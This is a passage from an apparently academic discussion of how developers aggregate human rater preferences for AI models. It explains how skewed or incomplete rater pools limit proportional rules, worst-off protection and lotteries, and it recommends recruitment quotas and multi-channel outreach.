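Matching outputs to tastes protects a minority only in proportion to its share of the rater pool, so it reproduces any skew in who took part. If the developer knows that the minority's true share is 40%, it can bring the result back to 40% by weighting the raters before applying the rule. Protecting the worst-off group and using a robust lottery are less sensitive to the skew because they don't depend on the groups' sizes. They can therefore partly make up for poor recruitment if some members of each group take part and the developer can identify them.

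None of the rules helps a group that is missing altogether, and the mathematical guarantees have the same limit. Brodkey and colleagues assume that the raters are drawn from the population that will use the model, and Haghtalab and colleagues guarantee stability only for the population from which the leaderboard samples its voters. If that population is Arena's visitors, even a perfectly stable leaderboard represents only them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise argues that pooled judgments from unrepresentative paid contractors don't amount to society's preferences.

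A rater pool can also include some members of a group but miss others with different tastes. If all the older people in a pool are keen users of image apps, a rule that protects older people, such as weighting by age, will serve only the tastes of older enthusiasts. DemPO's lottery had a similar limit, since it could choose only among people who had already joined PRISM.

Developers have to start correcting for missing groups before anyone votes. Xu and colleagues recommend setting recruitment quotas for different groups and using several channels to reach people whom a single website or app would miss. Developers could then show these raters deliberately varied outputs, as in Community Alignment, and record each person's choices separately. Without these steps, the choice between a lottery, a proportional mix and personal profiles would matter little for the missing groups.
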